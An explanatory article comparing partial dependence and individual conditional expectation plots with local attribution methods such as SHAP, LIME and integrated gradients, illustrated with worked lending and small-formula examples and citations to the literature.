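# Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots Compared with Local Feature Attribution

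## Two ways to explain a prediction model

Partial dependence (PD) plots and individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots show how a model's predictions change as one of its inputs changes. Local attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, take a single prediction and give each input a number for its contribution. Analysts use both on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks or sums of hundreds of decision trees. Both require only the ability to feed inputs to the model and record its outputs. Although both kinds of explanation concern the same inputs and the same model, reading one as a summary of the other can be badly misleading, as a small example shows.

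### A lending example

Suppose a lender wants to know how likely each new applicant is to default (stop repaying). The lender gives its records of past loans to a learning algorithm, which searches for a rule that turns facts about an applicant into a chance of default. This rule is a fitted model. The facts it takes in, such as income or existing debt, are its features, and the figure it returns for one applicant is a prediction. A real credit model may have dozens of features, but the invented one below has two, with two possible values each, so the whole model fits in four rows.

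| Income | Existing debt | Predicted chance of default | Applicants (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | 5% | 10 |
| High | Large | 10% | 40 |
| Low | Small | 15% | 40 |
| Low | Large | 40% | 10 |

A large debt raises the prediction by 5 percentage points for a high earner and by 25 for a low earner. The effect of debt varies with income because the model has an interaction between them, which is a part of its output that depends on two or more features jointly. If the increase were the same at both incomes, debt would have only a main effect, which is a part of the output that depends on debt alone.

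Any single figure for the effect of debt therefore has to average over incomes, and there are two ways to do it. One is to set every applicant's debt to large, leave their incomes as they are, and average the predictions for all 100 applicants. The average is 25% with a large debt and 10% with a small one, so a large debt adds 15 percentage points. Statisticians call this averaging over the marginal distribution of income, meaning the mix of incomes among all applicants, whatever they owe. A PD plot is a graph of such averages. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), it shows what the model would predict on average if the feature had a certain value for everyone.

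The other way is to leave everyone's debt unchanged and compare groups. The 50 applicants who actually have large debts have an average prediction of 16%, and the 50 with small debts have 13%, a difference of only 3 percentage points. This method averages over the conditional distribution of income, which is the mix of incomes among applicants with that level of debt. The difference is smaller this way because high earners hold most of the large debts here, and their incomes keep their predictions low.

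Jerome Friedman, the statistician who introduced PD plots, chose the marginal average for them. He argued in *Greedy Function Approximation* (1999) that a conditional average mixes the model's dependence on a feature with "apparent dependencies" that come only from the feature's association with other features. The 3-point difference above is such a mixture. But the marginal average includes 50 low earners with large debts, when the lender has only ever seen ten. If the lender had seen none, the PD plot would rest partly on extrapolation, meaning predictions for a kind of applicant absent from the data. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a documentation page for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, warns that correlated features lead to "absurd data points" in both kinds of plot.

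### "What if?" and "how much?"

Suppose an applicant has a low income and a large debt, and her predicted chance of default is 40%. She might ask a what-if question: what happens to the prediction if one feature changes? The table shows that with a small debt her prediction would be 15%, or 25 points lower. With a high income and the same large debt, it would be 10%, or 30 points lower.

She might also ask an attribution question, such as how much of this prediction is due to this feature. Answering it requires a starting point. SHAP uses the average prediction over all applicants, which is 14.5% here, leaving 25.5 points to explain. It divides these points among the features by averaging what each one adds over the different orders in which they could be considered. Debt gets 11.5 points and income gets 14.

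Both sets of numbers are correct. The what-if changes total 55 points because either change alone removes the unfavorable combination of low income and large debt, so the full effect of the combination is counted twice. SHAP values have to add up to 25.5 points, so the two features share that effect. An applicant who read her SHAP value of 11.5 points for debt as the effect of paying it off would underestimate that effect by more than half.

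The gap can be wider than this. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) consider a rule with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is 1 if at least one input is 1. When both are 1, changing either one alone doesn't affect the output. Earlier methods, which ignored one input at a time, therefore found both irrelevant, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered this plainly incorrect. Their own method starts from three quarters, the chance of a 1 when neither input is known, and gives each input half of the remaining quarter, or one eighth. That is a sensible answer for somebody who wants to know where the output came from, but zero is the right answer for somebody deciding whether to change a single input.

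The reverse happens as well. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) use a model that adds two features together and then adds twice their product. Both features average zero, and their correlation is 0.3. For a case with the values 1 and −0.7, the SHAP value of the first feature is zero, because its main effect contributes 0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4. Yet with the second feature held at −0.7, every unit added to the first lowers the prediction by 0.4. Hiabu and colleagues call the zero "quite misleading". The total is correct, but few readers will suspect that it combines two effects that cancel.

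A positive SHAP value also does not imply that raising the feature would raise the model's output, and a value of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a loan applicant who wonders whether a higher credit score would change the predicted probability of default. They prove that, for models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who has only the SHAP values cannot be sure of answering this question better than by random guessing, unless the user can assume more about the model or the data. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study in which researchers did infer from Shapley values near zero that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival measure. They advise defining the task and then querying the model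 repeatedly, which for one feature and one applicant amounts to drawing an ICE curve.

In a linear model, where each feature adds a fixed amount per unit and nothing interacts, the two questions are nearly the same. Moving a feature to its average changes the prediction by exactly the feature's SHAP value, with the sign reversed. LIME falls somewhere between the two questions even for complicated models. It fits a simple model to predictions near the case, and the coefficients are slopes, which describe the effect of small changes. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn a slope into a share of the prediction by multiplying it by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

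SHAP also requires a choice between marginal and conditional averages, because it needs predictions for an applicant when only some of her features are known and has to average over the rest. Researchers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each as ongoing. From here on, "SHAP value" without a qualifier means the interventional kind. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) considers a simpler option alongside these two, which is to replace each unknown feature with one fixed reference value.

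Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two kinds of SHAP value should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They fitted a model of default to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one after another in order of rank, and recorded the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear on the scale they used, and in that case the interventional value is the change from moving a feature to its average. The experiment still illustrates that an applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs to know which features it uses. Observational values can mislead her about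 that. In a second model, which predicted five-year mortality, observational values gave importance to body mass index even though it was not in the model, because it is correlated with features that were.

For a scientist, that may be an advantage. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to pick out only a few genes from a correlated group. Observational values spread the credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did.

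What-if answers also have a limit, because they describe the model and not the world. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook on exploring models, gives the example of a model that predicts survival in lung cancer from details of the treatment. Changing the treatment in the input shows how the prediction would change, but finding out how the patient's survival would change requires a causal model. Likewise, the applicant who pays off her debt can count on a lower prediction if nothing else about her changes, but this doesn't show that she has become less likely to default.

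### Global and local explanations

Textbooks usually sort explanation methods into global ones, which describe a whole model, and local ones, which concern a single case. Hiabu and colleagues distinguish three types. A "single-value global" method gives each feature one number for the whole model, such as an importance score. A method they call simply "global" gives each feature a function that depends only on that feature's own value. A local method gives an explanation that can depend on all of the case's feature values.

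A PD plot is global by this test because it gives every applicant with a large debt the same value, 25%. SHAP is local because its value for debt is 6.5 points for the high earner with a large debt and 11.5 points for the low earner with the same debt. Hiabu and colleagues show the same effect in real bicycle rental records, where SHAP values differ between observations with the same hour of the day or the same temperature. An analyst can look up a new applicant's debt on an existing PD plot, but Selbæk and Hammer point out that SHAP and LIME return numbers only for the cases already explained, with no function to evaluate for a new case.

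Plotting the SHAP values of many cases against the feature is useful, but it still doesn't produce a what-if curve. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares this kind of plot with PD and ICE plots on a standard test function in which two of the inputs interact. Both kinds of plot revealed the interaction. The PD and ICE plots also showed clearly that the output barely responds to either input while both are small, which was hard to see in the SHAP plot.

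ICE fits the scheme badly. A single ICE curve varies one feature while holding the applicant's other features fixed, so it depends on who the applicant is. In the lending example, the curve for debt runs from 5% to 10% for a high earner and from 15% to 40% for a low earner. That makes it local, although it is a curve and not a single number. The textbook chapter treats such curves as explanations of one case, using the example of Henry, a 47-year-old man travelling first class on the Titanic. One model predicts a 24.6% chance of survival for him, compared with 5.4% if he had been in second class and 45.4% if he had been a member of the deck crew. However, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, designed the ICE plot to show the curves of the whole sample together, so that a reader can see how far individuals depart from the average. Teaching materials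 reflect the difficulty. *Feature Effects*, part of a course from LMU Munich, lists ICE curves as local and their average, the PD curve, as global. Sokol's lecture slides, *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, give the scope as "local (per instance; generalises to cohort or global)".

This awkwardness rules out the common shorthand that PD and ICE plots explain the model while attribution explains the individual prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also explain a prediction about a Titanic passenger, a woman in third class. Their model gives her a 67% chance of survival, against 32% for passengers in general, and being female is the only one of her three features that counts in her favour. Her explanation is as individual as Henry's, but it divides up her prediction, whereas his shows what the prediction would have been if he had been slightly different.

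### Where the methods came from

Friedman circulated his draft in February 1999 and published it in October 2001. Most of it concerns gradient boosting, a way of building a model out of many small decision trees, and PD plots take up one section near the end. In that section Friedman also suggests an early form of ICE, drawing the curve for a few randomly selected cases to judge how much it varies around the average. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a joint gain among the players of a game, to the features behind a single prediction. Goldstein and colleagues first circulated their paper on ICE in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2015. They mention the Shapley approach among earlier tools but build on Friedman. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016),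 a forerunner of SHAP, explains the turn to single predictions by arguing that nobody can briefly summarise a complex model as a whole, but its behaviour for one case is easier to describe. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in May 2017 in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which brought six existing attribution methods, including LIME, into one family and proposed Shapley values as the common measure.

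## How partial dependence and ICE curves are computed and read

PD plots and ICE plots come out of the same calculation. Let f be the model, v the value written into the feature of interest, and z all the other features together. Friedman defined the PD function as the expected prediction when z varies over its marginal distribution:

PD(v) = E[f(v, z)]

Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so in practice the average runs over the n cases in a data set, where zᵢ stands for the other features of case i:

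PD(v) ≈ (1/n) × [f(v, z₁) + f(v, z₂) + … + f(v, zₙ)]

Each term in the bracket is a point on one ICE curve, ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, zᵢ). The full procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a grid of k values for the feature. For a number such as age, a common choice is evenly spaced values from the smallest observed to the largest, though Goldstein and colleagues use the observed values themselves. For a category such as the season, the grid is the list of categories.
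2. Write the first grid value into that feature for all n cases, and change nothing else.
3. Run the model on the n altered cases and record the predictions.
4. Do the same for the other grid values. The result is a table of predictions with a row for each case and a column for each grid value.
5. Plot each row as a line to get the ICE curves. Average each column and plot the averages to get the PD curve.

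For a categorical feature, a partial dependence plot shows one bar per category instead of a line. Christoph Molnar illustrates this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. To get the height of the summer bar, he relabels every day in the data as a summer day and averages the model's predictions.

### A worked example with four people

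The two-feature model of Hiabu and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand:

f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂

Suppose the data contain four people, A to D, whose values of x₂ are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The feature of interest is x₁, and the grid is −1, 0 and 1.

| Person | x₂ | Prediction at x₁ = −1 | Prediction at x₁ = 0 | Prediction at x₁ = 1 | Change per unit of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
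| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| D | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Average (PD) | | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The PD curve correctly shows that the average prediction rises by 1 for every unit of x₁, but none of the four people's predictions rises at that rate. A's falls, B's doesn't change, and C's and D's rise two or three times as fast.

The slope of a person's curve is 1 + 2·x₂, so the slope of the PD curve depends on the average of x₂ in the data. That average is zero here, but in a group where it was −0.5, the same model's PD curve would be flat. A PD curve therefore describes a model together with a particular set of cases, and it can change with the population even if the model stays the same.

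The table also omits the four people's real values of x₁, because the calculation overwrites them. If A's real value is −1, two of the three predictions in A's row are for hypothetical versions of A.

### Reading an ICE plot

If the feature of interest does not interact with any other feature, the model can be written as f(v, z) = g(v) + h(z), where v is the value of that feature and z is the values of the others. The gap between two people's ICE curves is then the difference between their values of h, which is the same at every v, so the curves are parallel. If the curves are not parallel, the feature interacts with at least one other feature in the model.

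Crossing curves are the clearest sign of an interaction. At x₁ = −1, person A has the highest prediction of the four and D the lowest, and at x₁ = 1 the order of all four is reversed. Curves that don't cross can also show an interaction. In the lending example, the curves for a high earner and a low earner never meet, but the gap between them widens from 10 points at a small debt to 30 at a large one. The PD curve alone cannot show these interactions, because parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average.

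The shape of the curves depends on the scale of the vertical axis. The functions in scikit-learn can plot either a predicted probability or the raw score behind it. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up its terms in log-odds and then converts the sum to a probability. Without interaction terms, its ICE curves are parallel in log-odds but not in probability, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. A reader who sees curves fan out on a probability scale should check the raw-score scale before concluding that features interact.

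Most ICE plots mark each curve with a dot at the case's real feature value, the only point where the curve gives the model's prediction for a real case. Goldstein and colleagues treat every other point on the curve as an extrapolation, and the dots show how far each part of the plot lies from the data. Molnar, in the chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, draws the curve for temperature on one winter day in the bicycle data. The predicted number of rentals at its right-hand end is unreliable because it is for a winter day at 30 degrees Celsius. PD plots have no such dots, so Molnar recommends marking the observed values along the horizontal axis. In the bicycle model, predicted rentals stop falling as the wind rises from 25 to 35 km/h, and Molnar attributes this to the small number of such days in the training data.

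#### Centred and derivative plots

Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare, even when their shapes differ. A centred ICE plot removes the differences in height by choosing an anchor value a and subtracting each curve's own prediction at that value:

centred ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, zᵢ) − f(a, zᵢ)

With the anchor at −1, the four curves above become (0, −1, −2), (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 3, 6). They now start at the same point, and each curve's height at the right-hand edge is the total effect of moving x₁ from −1 to 1 for that person. Goldstein and colleagues found the smallest or largest observed value the most readable anchor, and scikit-learn uses the first value on the axis. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* instead anchors both the ICE curves and the PD curve at the centre or mean of the inputs. The choice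 of anchor shifts the curves up or down but does not change their shapes.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate centring on a model of Boston house prices. They fitted a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to predict the median home price in each census tract, and then varied the age of the homes. The PD curve was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. When they centred the ICE curves at the lowest age, some rose and others fell, differing by up to about 14% of the whole range of prices. They then coloured the curves by number of rooms, which is a likely reason for the difference. The predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others.

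A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve in place of its height:

derivative ICEᵢ(v) = ∂f(v, zᵢ)/∂v

If the feature has no interactions, every case has the same slope at a given v, so the plot shows a single line. In the four-person example, it shows four flat lines instead, at −1, 0, 2 and 3. The plot is most useful for locating an interaction. In the Boston model, the slopes were close to zero for every tract when the average home was less than about 60 years old, but beyond that age some were positive and some negative. Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the slopes underneath to show where they diverge.

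Derivative plots are hard to use with models built from decision trees. These models' predictions change in steps, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The software of Goldstein and colleagues smooths each curve before computing the slope, so the plot depends partly on the smoothing. In an earlier edition of his textbook, Molnar calls the derivative plot slow to compute and "rather impractical".

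#### Too many lines

A data set with thousands of cases yields thousands of ICE curves, so analysts usually make the lines transparent or draw only a random sample. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) illustrates a deeper problem with artificial data in which the prediction follows a parabola in one feature, opening upwards for some cases and downwards for others, with an average of zero. Three different kinds of fitted model gave a PD curve near zero and widely spread, tangled ICE curves. The paper acknowledges that these curves reveal an effect that the average hides, but argues that they don't show whether a model adds or multiplies its features, or how the interaction came to be hidden.

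This claim is too strong in general, because parallel curves do show that the feature enters the model as a separate term in a sum. It is fair for tangled curves, which show that the effect differs between cases but not which other feature is responsible. Colouring the curves by another feature can help if the analyst guesses the right one. The analyst can also draw a separate PD curve for each subgroup, as Molnar does with a model that predicts the sex of penguins from their measurements. Across all penguins, the model predicts that heavier birds are less likely to be female. The same holds within the Adelie and Gentoo species, but body mass makes little difference for Chinstraps.

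An interaction in the plot may not reflect anything outside the model, since a flexible model can pick up interactions from noise. Goldstein and colleagues propose a test modelled on a police line-up. The analyst first fits a version of the model that cannot contain the suspected interaction, then adds reshuffled errors to its predictions to create 19 artificial data sets without the interaction. The analyst fits the original type of model to each one, draws the 19 ICE plots, and hides the real plot among them. If there were no real interaction, a viewer would pick out the true plot only one time in 20. In a model of a depression trial, the plot for the type of treatment stood out clearly. In a model of wine ratings, the plot for acidity (pH) was easy to confuse with one of the fakes, and Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence there modest.

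### When the average curve is enough

Friedman identified two situations in which the PD curve loses nothing essential. In the additive case, f(v, z) = g(v) + h(z), and averaging over the data gives

PD(v) = g(v) + average of h

The PD curve then has exactly the shape of the feature's own term g, moved up or down by a constant. In the multiplicative case, f(v, z) = g(v) × h(z), and

PD(v) = g(v) × average of h

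so the curve recovers g up to a constant factor. Both results hold even when the features are correlated. Averages over the conditional distribution generally lack this property unless the features are independent, which was part of Friedman's case against them.

Friedman writes that the PD function gives a "complete description" of how the prediction varies with the feature in both cases. For a product, this is true only of the shape. Adding 0.5 to the four-person model turns it into the product 2·(x₁ + 0.5)·(x₂ + 0.5), and the PD curve recovers a straight line in x₁. But the model multiplies this line by −1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for D, while the PD curve uses the average over all four people, 1, which has the wrong sign for A. When the average factor is zero, the PD curve vanishes, as it did for the parabolas in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*.

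Analysts can also use Friedman's result to train models. If an engineer knows the formula by which a feature enters a sum or a product, the PD curve must follow that formula apart from two constants, so a model can be trained to follow it more closely. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) do this with neural networks in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*. They train each network to reduce a weighted sum of its prediction error and the gap between its PD curve and the expected formula. If the constants are unknown, the procedure estimates them during training.

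In one test, Claes and colleagues predicted the strength of concrete, which grows roughly with the logarithm of its age. With training sets of 25 to 100 samples, the constraint improved predictions most when data were scarcest, and the advantage disappeared by 100 samples. The larger gain came when they trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older concrete. Networks constrained to follow the logarithm at evenly spaced ages across the full range did far better than unconstrained ones. Networks constrained only at the ages in the training data did not reliably improve, which suggests that the benefit came from applying the constraint at ages missing from that data. The constraint applies only to an average, so a network could satisfy "PD = x₁" perfectly by learning the four-person model, in which nobody's curve has that slope. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining ICE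 curves as future work.

An analyst who doesn't know the form of the model needs to check how much the average hides. Friedman's check uses the curves of a few random cases, and an ICE plot extends it to the whole data set. Friedman also proposed a numerical check, which correlates the model's predictions with the sum, or the product, of two PD functions, one for the chosen feature and one for all the other features jointly. A correlation near 1 means that the feature can be described separately from the others.

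Friedman predicted income from 9,409 questionnaires filled in by shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Models made of single-split trees, which cannot contain interactions, had 0.60 times the error of the best constant guess. Larger trees lowered this only to 0.59, so Friedman kept the additive model, which its PD curves describe completely. One curve shows predicted income rising with age until the 45–54 group and falling afterwards.

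The other data set describes 13,317 garnets, and the task is to predict their titanium concentration. The most robust of Friedman's methods had a relative error of 0.57 with single-split trees and 0.43 with larger trees. Much of what the model with larger trees had learned was interactions between features, which single-feature PD curves could not show.

### Two features at once

The definition of PD extends to two features by setting both and averaging over the rest. With v and w as the two chosen values, and z now standing for the remaining features:

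PD(v, w) ≈ (1/n) × [f(v, w, z₁) + f(v, w, z₂) + … + f(v, w, zₙ)]

Partial dependence on two features forms a surface, which software draws as a heat map, a contour plot or a perspective drawing. In Friedman's garnet example, the surface for gallium and zirconium shows that predicted titanium hardly depends on either element when the other is at its lowest, and that the effect of each grows as the other increases. In scikit-learn's bicycle example, humidity is the main influence on predicted rentals above 20 degrees Celsius, while temperature and humidity both matter in cooler weather.

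A two-feature PD plot averages over every other feature, so it can conceal a three-way interaction just as a single curve can conceal a two-way one. Friedman recommended grouping features that interact in complicated ways, but a plot on paper or a screen can show only about two features at once. ICE plots reach their limit sooner, because with two features each case's curve would become a surface and the surfaces would overlap. The four-person model has only two features, so its two-feature PD plot requires no averaging and shows the model's predictions directly.

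### What the calculation costs

The procedure needs k × n predictions for each feature, which is 12 in the four-person example but far more for large datasets. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, timed it with a 100-tree model on card transaction data with 472,432 rows and 397 features. Drawing a PD curve for every feature with only five grid values each requires up to about 940 million predictions and took 58.5 minutes in scikit-learn. They estimate 19 hours for 100 grid values. A two-feature plot needs k² × n predictions, and they estimate that plotting all pairs of features at five values each would take 35 days.

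The simplest way to reduce computation is to average over a random sample of the rows. Claes and colleagues point out that the estimate stays unbiased, although it becomes noisier. For the card transactions, a sample of 1,000 rows would cut the number of predictions by a factor of more than 400. An ICE curve for a single case needs no averaging and requires only k predictions.

Friedman gave a shortcut for models made of decision trees that goes through each tree once per grid value without using the training data again. It starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the feature of interest, it follows only the branch that matches the grid value and keeps the weight unchanged. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies each branch's weight by the share of training cases at that split that took it. The result is the weighted average of the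 values at the leaves, where the branches end. On the card transactions, scikit-learn's version of this method took 3.3 seconds instead of 58.5 minutes.

The shortcut is approximate and can be far off, as the lending example shows. Suppose a tree splits first on debt and then on income. For a large debt, the shortcut follows the large-debt branch, where 40 of the 50 applicants have high incomes. It gives the 10% prediction a weight of 0.8 and the 40% prediction a weight of 0.2, which yields 16%. For a small debt, it yields 13%. The true PD values are 25% for a large debt and 10% for a small one. The shortcut gives the same difference of 3 percentage points as the conditional average, which Friedman designed PD plots to avoid.

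A second tree that splits first on income and then on debt can make the same four predictions. Its first split divides the applicants evenly, so both weights are 0.5 and the shortcut gives the correct 25% and 10%. Two models with identical predictions can thus receive different PD curves because their splits are in a different order. Wettenstein and colleagues credit the paper on FastPD, a rival method, with pointing out this inconsistency. It matters in practice because scikit-learn uses the shortcut by default for the tree models that support it. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the two methods should usually be close but will probably disagree when features are correlated. Scikit-learn computes ICE curves only by the full calculation.

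Fast methods can now compute exact PD curves for trees because each leaf has a fixed value and a list of conditions that a case must meet to reach it. A leaf contributes to the PD curve at v only if v meets the leaf's conditions on the feature of interest. Its contribution is then its value times the share of all cases that meet its conditions on the other features. In the lending example, the leaf for a large debt and a low income contributes 40% × 0.5, the leaf for a large debt and a high income contributes 10% × 0.5, and the total is the correct 25%. The share doesn't depend on v, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for the entire grid.

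Wettenstein and colleagues' method, Woodelf++, adapts their earlier algorithm for SHAP values and treats each path from the top of a tree to a leaf separately. On the card transactions, it computed exact PD curves for all features in 14.5 seconds with five grid values and 14.8 seconds with 100, while FastPD took 99 seconds in both cases. Woodelf++ took 19 seconds for all pairs of features. These speedups apply only to tree models, so a neural network still requires the full calculation or a sample.

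Faster computation also improves the curves by allowing a finer grid, since a coarse one can miss abrupt changes. Wettenstein and colleagues describe a hypothetical fraud model that assigns higher risk to people who leave their stated salary at a default of 60,000. Even 1,000 evenly spaced points might miss an effect that occurs at a single value. But a tree model's output can change only at the thresholds where its trees split, so a grid made of those thresholds captures every step. For the amount of a card transaction, 66 such points reproduced the curve exactly, while 100 evenly spaced points misplaced the jumps.

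### One curve and one prediction

An ICE curve shows how a model's prediction for a single case would change if one feature took different values and the others stayed the same. It covers large changes as well as small ones, and it can reveal thresholds. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* compares two models' predictions for Henry, a 47-year-old Titanic passenger. The logistic regression model predicts a much higher chance of survival if he were younger than 20, while the random forest's prediction rises substantially only below about age 13. Molnar recommends such curves as a complement to SHAP and LIME.

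Single-feature curves do not show what happens when several features change together. Suppose person A in the four-person example has x₁ = −1 as well as x₂ = −1, which gives a prediction of 0. Raising either feature to 1 while leaving the other at −1 lowers the prediction to −2, so A's two curves make both changes look harmful. Yet raising both features to 1 raises the prediction to 4. A two-feature surface for A would show this, but with 20 features there are 190 such surfaces, and none of them covers a change in three features.

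An ICE curve also does not determine how the present prediction should be shared among the features. A's curve for x₁ is the line −1 − x₁. A simpler model, f = x₂ − x₁, gives A the same curve and the same prediction of 0. Increasing x₁ lowers everyone's prediction at the same rate in the simpler model, but it raises the average prediction in the original model, where A's curve slopes downwards only because x₁ interacts with x₂. If x₁ averages zero and is uncorrelated with x₂, the SHAP value of x₁ for person A is 1 in the simpler model and 0 in the original one. The two values differ because SHAP also uses the model's predictions for other values of x₂, which A's curve for x₁ does not include.

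## How local attribution divides up one prediction

The three main families of local attribution method differ in the information they use to divide up a prediction. Gradient methods use the model's slope at the case being explained. LIME uses predictions for artificial cases near that case, and SHAP uses predictions for mixtures of the case and other people's records.

### Gradients

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed explaining a single classification by the gradient of the predicted probability. The gradient contains one slope for each feature, which is the slope of the case's ICE curve at the case's actual value for that feature. Each slope is measured in units of prediction per unit of the feature, such as percentage points per year of age. Comparing the slopes for age and income therefore requires deciding how many dollars count as much as a year.

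A slope also differs from a feature's share of the prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Multiplying each slope by its feature value, a method known as gradient times input, gives these two amounts, which are in the same unit as the prediction.

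The amounts above add up to the total because that model is linear. They don't for person A in the four-person example, where the model is x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ and x₁ = x₂ = −1. A's prediction is 0, but both slopes are −1, so gradient times input gives each feature +1, for a total of 2. The extra 2 comes from the product term, which equals 2 for A and which the method counts in full for both features.

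The slope can also be zero for a feature that affects the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one feature that equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Gradients are of little use for models built from decision trees for the same reason.

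Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, requires a baseline, which is a reference case such as a black image or a row of zeros. For each feature, the method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. In the flat example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, so multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. For person A, with a baseline of zero, each feature gets 0 because its own term of −1 cancels its half of the product term. The attributions always add up to the prediction minus the baseline's prediction. Computing them for a neural network takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

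### LIME

LIME needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure for a text classifier roughly as follows.

1. List the words in the text. Each is a yes-or-no feature, present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the prediction.
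4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Copies much further away than σ hardly count.
5. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear model in those words to the weighted predictions.
6. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right about 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

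A number such as income has no natural "absent" state, so the standard software cuts each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. It then creates artificial cases, 5,000 by default, by picking a random bin for each feature and a value inside that bin, ignoring correlations between features. The inputs of the linear model record whether each artificial value is in the same bin as the real one, and artificial cases with more mismatches get less weight.

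*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for the LIME coefficient under these settings. If the neighbourhood is very wide, the coefficient is the average prediction for artificial cases in the same bin as the case being explained, minus the average for those in the other bins. It has the same unit as the prediction, so it is not a slope. Two people whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ, so the coefficients won't necessarily add up to the prediction.

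#### The width of the neighbourhood

The lending example shows how the neighbourhood's width affects the coefficients. For the applicant with a low income and a large debt, an artificial applicant gets a weight of 1 if both features match hers, w if one differs, and w² if both do, where w is between 0 and 1 and grows with the width. The least-squares coefficient for her large debt is (25 + 5w)/(1 + w) percentage points. When the neighbourhood is very narrow, w is close to 0 and the coefficient is close to 25, the rise in her own ICE curve from a small debt to a large one. Widening the neighbourhood moves w towards 1 and lowers the coefficient towards 15, the rise in the PD plot.

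Very narrow neighbourhoods are hard to use in practice because the software also applies a small penalty on large coefficients. When nearly all the weights are tiny, this penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend wide neighbourhoods. The default neighbourhood is already wide when there are many features, which makes LIME's coefficients much less local than its full name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, suggests.

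If an analyst switches the bins off, the coefficients are slopes. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study a version that draws points from a normal distribution centred on the case and weights them equally. They prove that, with enough points, its coefficients converge to the average gradient over the neighbourhood. The coefficients therefore depend on the neighbourhood's width. For the function that flattens at 1, the coefficient at x = 2 is about 0.02 if the points have a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.16 if it is 1, and 0.31 if it is 2, because a wider neighbourhood includes more of the rising part.

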